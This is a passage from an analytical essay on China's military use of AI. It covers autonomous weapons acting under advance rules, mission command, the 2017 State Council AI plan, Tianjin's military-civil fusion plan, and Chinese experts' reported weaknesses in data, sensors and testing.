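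Advance rules also give the officer less power to stop a mistake. If the officer notices an error in the rules after one minute, individual approval will have given at most two weapons permission to fire, and the officer can refuse the other 198. Under advance rules, all 200 may already have fired, and the officer can recall only those that are still in flight, can accept a new order and have a working link to headquarters. Jamming may have cut that link, and the risk of jamming is one reason for giving the weapons autonomy.

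A mixed arrangement would keep some human judgement. If the systems handled 180 clear cases and referred 20 doubtful ones to the officer, the officer would need ten minutes to decide them. Ten officers sharing all 200 requests would also need ten minutes. The bottleneck in the example is the single approver, so an army could relieve it by letting either more officers or machines approve requests.

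### Is this decentralization?

In one sense command is dispersed, because decisions happen in many places, close to the target, and no headquarters has to approve each one. But a decision made far from the center can still leave little to local judgement. A battery that fires whenever a target meets five conditions is carrying out the choice of whoever wrote the conditions. By this measure the November proposal could make command more centralized, because a general's rules would govern thousands of small actions that the general could never have supervised in person.

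No set of rules foresees every case, so some discretion passes from the center to the machines that interpret the rules and the engineers who design them. Junior officers gain discretion only if the rules reserve choices for them, and Sheng, Liang and Song do not say whether the rules should. They write of "combat nodes", a term that can cover a drone as well as a company of soldiers. They assign the design of the rules to people but do not name the level of command or the institution responsible. In a chain of command like the one Hsu describes, the most important rules would probably come from the Central Military Commission or the theater commands.

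This may be why the proposal can appear in a Party newspaper without seeming to challenge Party control. Party committees and political officers share authority with commanders in PLA units. A committee cannot meet during an engagement that lasts seconds, but it can review rules beforehand. Delegating to machines under approved rules would be politically easier than delegating to lieutenants, whose loyalty and judgement the Party would have to trust in the moment. None of the writers makes this argument, but it fits the textbook's emphasis on political work and its praise for obedient weapons.

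### Mission command and trust in junior officers

Western armies address slow central control differently, through mission command. A superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. If the plan fails or communications break down, a junior officer is supposed to depart from the plan to serve its purpose. For example, an officer told to seize a bridge so the army can cross a river might look for a ford if the bridge has been destroyed. A system with a rule for seizing bridges has no instruction for finding a ford unless someone wrote one.

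Mission command and the November proposal both allow quick local action within limits set from above, but mission command relies on a person who understands the purpose behind the order, while the proposal relies on conditions precise enough for a machine to check. Noon and Bassler think mission command may give American forces "a margin of advantage" if the two sides' technology turns out to be roughly equal. That depends on the Americans practicing it under pressure. Automation puts pressure on them as well, and letting drones fire by rule would not be mission command on either side. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, published by the US Marine Corps University, links the conduct of war to turning the commander's intent into action, but also discusses a "hyperwar" in which human decisions almost disappear from the OODA loop.

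Some PLA writers want commanders to trust their subordinates more. In their June 2026 article on "precise command", Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao warn that commanders with detailed information may interfere too much, get lost in local details and suppress their subordinates' initiative and creativity. Better sensors make this worse, since a general who can watch a platoon is tempted to command it. They recommend tight control over key forces and key points in the battle, and more freedom elsewhere, with the amount depending on the mission, the complexity of the environment and the subordinates' ability. This is close to mission command, but they still speak of initiative "within the task framework", and the ability criterion lets a superior who doubts a subordinate keep control.

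Three days earlier, *PLA Daily* published an example from everyday army life. A company commander in the 82nd Group Army gave a squad leader named Yao a week to prepare "all the equipment" for a training course. Yao assembled the specialist training gear but left out the life jackets and first-aid kits because he did not realize the order covered them. Another squad leader, Tian, had gone beyond his instructions while setting up a field storehouse. He planned which supplies to bring in first, and they were all under cover when heavy rain came. In a comment printed with the story, a sergeant named Cui Zhaorong writes that soldiers should not be mere "tools" and should carry out orders creatively, based on a deep understanding of what the superior intends. A political officer, Liu Zhichao, concludes instead that superiors should give clearer orders.

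The story is about life jackets and storage, so it is weak evidence of how much freedom a junior officer would have in combat. The PLA's campaign and tactics manuals would be better evidence, but Wuthnow observed in 2021 that the core texts at those levels were old. The latest edition of *Science of Campaigns* (战役学) was from 2006, although the Central Military Commission had issued a new outline for joint operations in November 2020.

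Cui's advice is nonetheless in tension with the textbook's praise for weapons that obey with "no discount". Yao did what he took the order to mean and nothing more, as an obedient machine would. Cui wants soldiers to fill in what the order left out, and asks superiors to be more tolerant when they get it wrong. He limits that tolerance to slips that do not involve matters of principle, and in the PLA the Party decides what those are.

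## Which advantages do the sources claim for China, and which weaknesses do they admit?

Chinese officials claim that their political system can concentrate money and people on AI, and that the country has unusually large amounts of data and demand. Military writers add that a change in the form of war gives a weaker army a chance to overtake a stronger one. But Chinese defense experts complain that the PLA lacks good combat data, high-quality sensors, reliable communications, common standards and adequate testing.

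### The meanings of "system"

These claims can look more political in English than they are, because translators use "system" for several Chinese words. 体系 means a whole made of linked parts, as in the PLA's term for a combat system (作战体系). 系统 usually means a single technical system, such as a computer system. 体制 means the way a body such as an army or government is organized, as in the joint command system that Hsu describes. 制度 means a set of institutions, as in "socialist system" (社会主义制度).

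When PLA writers call for superiority in a confrontation between systems (体系), they usually mean that one side's sensors, networks, commanders and weapons should fight together better than the other's. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two academics in Beijing, use 体系 in this sense in a Chinese journal article on AI and the form of war. They divide the "informatized combat system" into units, structure and processes, and analyze how AI affects each.

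### The 2017 AI plan

The claim about the political order appears in the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017, three months before Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), one of the plan's four basic principles includes using "the advantages of the socialist system [制度] to concentrate forces to do major undertakings." "Concentrating forces" is an old Party slogan for the state's ability to direct money, people and institutions toward a few large goals. In the plan it refers to organizing research projects, research bases and recruitment, and the State Council does not connect it with fighting.

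The next principle is that the market should dominate. Companies are to choose the technical approach and take the lead in setting standards for commercial products, while the government plans, supports and regulates. The two principles can conflict because a company may prefer to build a profitable shopping assistant rather than the sensor software an army wants.

The translators, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), argued in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* that government scientists and planners were unlikely to lead, because private firms were developing the data and could pay more for talent. They expected China to be among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030, but thought the plan might not be the reason. Chinese success in AI would therefore be weak evidence for the State Council's claim about socialism.

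The State Council also lists more concrete advantages: growing technical ability, "massive data resources", huge demand for applications and an open market. It calls this combination unique to China. It also says that China ranks second in the world for scientific papers and patented inventions in AI, and leads in speech and image recognition. These are mostly civilian strengths, and some transfer poorly to war. For example, millions of phone photographs can help a program recognize faces, but not distinguish a real missile launcher from a decoy.

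In the same passage, the State Council admits that China trails the developed countries overall. It says China lacks major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, is weak in key equipment and high-end chips, and has far too few leading researchers. It adds that China's institutes and companies lack international influence. The State Council set targets for closing the gap in three steps.

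| Year | Aim | Core AI industry (RMB) | Related industries (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

The monetary figures measure the size of an industry and are weak evidence of military strength. The State Council names "national defense construction" among the fields that should use AI widely by 2025, and again for 2030, but gives no figure for it.

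Most of the military content is in one paragraph on military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the military. The State Council wants AI to support command and decision-making, "military deduction" (军事推演, meaning war-gaming and simulation) and defense equipment. To this end, it calls for regular contact between research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry, along with common technical standards, shared research platforms and two-way technology transfer.

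Creemers and colleagues warn against reading too much into individual phrases in the plan, some of which they think officials included only to soothe parts of the bureaucracy. They see the plan as a long wish list with little explanation of how to achieve it, and contrast it with the American Moon landing, which had one clear aim. The military is only one of the plan's concerns, alongside problems such as the cost of healthcare in an aging country. Even so, Creemers and colleagues expected the government to commit considerable resources to it.

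### Military-civil fusion in Tianjin

The port city of Tianjin drew up one of the most detailed local plans for fusion, partly to carry out the national AI plan. Tianjin's plan covers 2018 to 2020 and looks ahead to 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has published an English summary of it.

City officials planned to work with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences on drones and "intelligent operating systems", and to bring two PLA universities together with local research centers. They also planned a platform to match the military's needs with local suppliers, under the guidance of the science ministry and the Central Military Commission's science and technology body. Local companies could use it to bid for PLA research and production contracts. Private firms would also gain access "in an orderly way" to major military facilities and defense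 laboratories.

Technology was also meant to move the other way, from the defense industry into commercial products. Some projects served both markets from the start. City officials wanted brain-computer interface research to produce both wheelchairs for disabled people and automatic sniper rifles controlled by thought. Another project was an underwater glider that collects temperature and salinity data for oceanographers. The data are also useful to navies because temperature and salinity affect sonar.

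Much of Tianjin's plan deals with weaknesses the State Council had admitted a year earlier. Officials there wanted supercomputer processors with at least 256 cores, Chinese switching chips for major weapons, and other "independently controllable" products that foreign suppliers could not cut off. Export controls already prevented China from buying high-end machines for polishing precision optics, so Tianjin planned to develop its own.

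CSET is slightly too harsh in describing the plan as silent on how the city would fund its objectives. The officials listed central subsidies, a local industry fund and corporate bonds as possible sources, but they did not set out a budget and gave few details of how they would review progress. The document is good evidence of what a city government intended in 2018, but it doesn't cover what the city's companies later delivered.

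Fusion is also hard to call a uniquely Chinese advantage. According to CSET, Chinese writers hold up the United States as the model, because private American companies already supply the military with advanced technology. Tianjin relied largely on incentives that a market economy could also offer, letting companies bid for contracts, borrow money and use laboratories. In their commentary on the national plan, Creemers and colleagues wrote that civilian breakthroughs would not necessarily be easy to reuse for military purposes.

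### The latecomer's chance

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, expected AI to help China for a different reason. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that in October 2017, days after Xi's congress speech, Liu called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". The phrase (弯道超车) comes from racing, where a driver who can't pass a faster car on a straight road can pass it by taking the inside line in a bend.

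For armies, the reasoning is that the leader has spent decades on weapons, training and organization suited to the existing form of war. When the form changes, some of that investment loses its value, and the leader may be slow to give it up. A follower has less to protect and can go directly to the new equipment. Xiao Tianliang's team makes the same basic argument in the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, that a new form of war gives a follower the chance to overtake.

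Liu also warned in March 2017, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" (quoted in The Strategy Bridge). Any military can take advantage of the disruption, and one that hesitates could fall further behind. Liu expected AI to bring about "a profound Revolution in Military Affairs", according to NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University. His argument depends on a change of that scale, because a smaller one would leave most of the leading military's investment intact.

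Jia and Wang expect a smaller change. They regard current AI as a tool for processing data, which makes the units of an informatized force more capable, its networks more flexible and its decisions faster. They describe the result as "informatized warfare based on intelligent units". They think this will strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence and help preserve the fragile balance between them. If they are right, AI will most benefit the army that already has the best sensors and networks, and the leader could keep its lead. This possibility is awkward for the PLA, which began intelligentization before it had finished informatization.

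The Soviet Union's experience also suggests that foresight is not enough. According to The Strategy Bridge, the Soviet Union was the first to recognize how information technology would transform war. Soviet thinkers worked out the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which links sensors to long-range weapons, but the United States had the advantage in the underlying technology. The Strategy Bridge judged in 2017 that China was better placed than the Soviet Union had been, since it already had the technological prerequisites for military innovation.

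In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, written for a Taiwanese defense research institute, Chai and Hsieh (2024) agree that intelligentization opens a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow the generational gap with the US military. But they expect American technology restrictions, among other factors, to keep China behind in military AI in the short term. The PLA could compensate by concentrating on particular areas of combat, or by combining its existing equipment in new tactics. This is more plausible than overtaking the United States everywhere at once, because a war over Taiwan would not require China to lead in every military use of AI.

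In September 2025, military experts at the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's annual security conference, told the *Global Times* that the PLA must lead military intelligentization as well as adapt to it (Guo Yuandan, 2025). Responding to foreign suspicion of China's new weapons, they said China would defend peace even if it had the world's most advanced intelligent weapons.

### What Chinese experts complain about

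Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, studied what Chinese specialists write for each other. He searched a large Chinese database for journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". After removing irrelevant results, he read 130 articles and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of these, researchers in the defense industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

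Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts are in the PLA. He also counted some recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that open criticism of the military can damage a career. That is sensible, but an author can recommend better sensors without thinking that China's are bad. Many of the authors also had no access to secret programs. The articles are most useful where they describe a specific problem.

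Some of the most specific complaints are that the PLA is short of the data it needs, despite the huge civilian data resources that the 2017 plan lists as an advantage. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data is still on paper and that the PLA seldom digitizes it. Others complained that the PLA keeps poor track of its data and struggles to share it between services. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data of its own, and exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Even in a war, confusion and enemy deception would make it hard to label the data correctly.

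As remedies, the specialists suggested that the PLA simulate more data, use methods that learn from small samples, build human knowledge into its systems, or hire commercial data companies. Hiring companies, another example of military-civil fusion, could lower costs and help the PLA organize the data it already has, but the companies can't supply records of a war that China has not fought.

Equipment was another concern. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that China makes many kinds of sensors but that they are much worse than the best foreign ones. He reported that the industry feared it would be "impossible" to get the most advanced technology from developed countries. Other authors described data links with too little capacity for drone video, jamming that cuts drones off from their ground stations, and the difficulty of communicating underwater. Few wrote about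 chips, but nearly all the articles appeared before the United States imposed semiconductor export controls in October 2022.

The experts also found military standards inadequate, which weakens the claim about concentrating forces. A centralized state ought to be good at setting common standards, yet one article described development in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Without shared standards, weapons from different makers may not exchange data, and the PLA cannot join them into the combat system its theorists want. Some of the Chinese authors pointed out that American forces also have trouble connecting their systems, so China's political system may not be causing the problem or be able to fix it.

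Testing autonomous weapons is hard for every army because nobody can try them in every situation they might face. The specialists added that tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that the PLA lacks standards for them. Some wanted manufacturers to test each part separately and then again within the larger system, because a drone that works alone can still fail in a swarm.

Pressure for speed could make this worse. Wang Xintian, deputy political commissar of a PLA institute for defense innovation, has argued that the traditional approach to research, built around individual pieces of equipment, no longer meets the military's needs. He said research, trials and even deployment could take place in parallel, according to Liu Zhen of the *South China Morning Post*. Troops would get new systems sooner and could report problems from actual use, but they would also be using weapons whose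 faults testers had not yet found.

Some of the complaints in Bresnick's study are now out of date. One was that AI handled abstract concepts and reasoning poorly, and AI has advanced enormously since 2022. The practical complaints, such as records kept on paper and the difficulty of sending signals through seawater, may have stayed true for longer because better algorithms don't fix them.

Most of the specialists thought the United States was ahead in military AI, but they generally believed the PLA could overtake the US military if it developed the technology quickly and used it well. Many called AI a "double-edged sword" that could encourage preemptive strikes and arms races. They favored developing it anyway because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

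### Would one-party rule help in an AI war?

The State Council, in its 2017 plan, claims an advantage in mobilizing resources for research. Neither it nor Liu in these remarks argues that one-party rule wins wars fought with AI, and Bresnick reports no such argument from the specialists. Officials still make appeals similar to the State Council's. In May 2026, a senior military official urged the country to "coordinate and allocate resources from all sides" in emerging fields, and named AI among the frontier technologies to develop, according to Jiang (2026), in *Military official emphasizes innovation, self-reliance*. That appeal also concerns building up industry and defense, and does not explain why a Party-led army would use AI better in battle.

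Outside analysts have come closer to that argument. In 2017 The Strategy Bridge suggested that the PLA's habits of command might make it readier than the US military to rely on machines. Senior officers are reluctant to delegate, and information technology has encouraged them to bypass intermediate levels and direct small units themselves, a practice known as "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). AI might appeal to them because it would let them rely less on subordinates whose ability or judgement they doubt. The PLA might then worry less about keeping people in the loop, and so act faster.

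The article infers this from the PLA's culture and presents it as a possibility. Bresnick's study gives a reason to doubt it, because many of the specialists in it did not want the PLA to use AI that it could not explain, predict or control. They feared that such systems would start or escalate wars, kill civilians and hit Chinese forces. They also thought that soldiers who distrusted a system would use it badly or not at all. Commanders who are reluctant to trust junior officers may be equally reluctant to trust AI whose reasoning nobody can follow.
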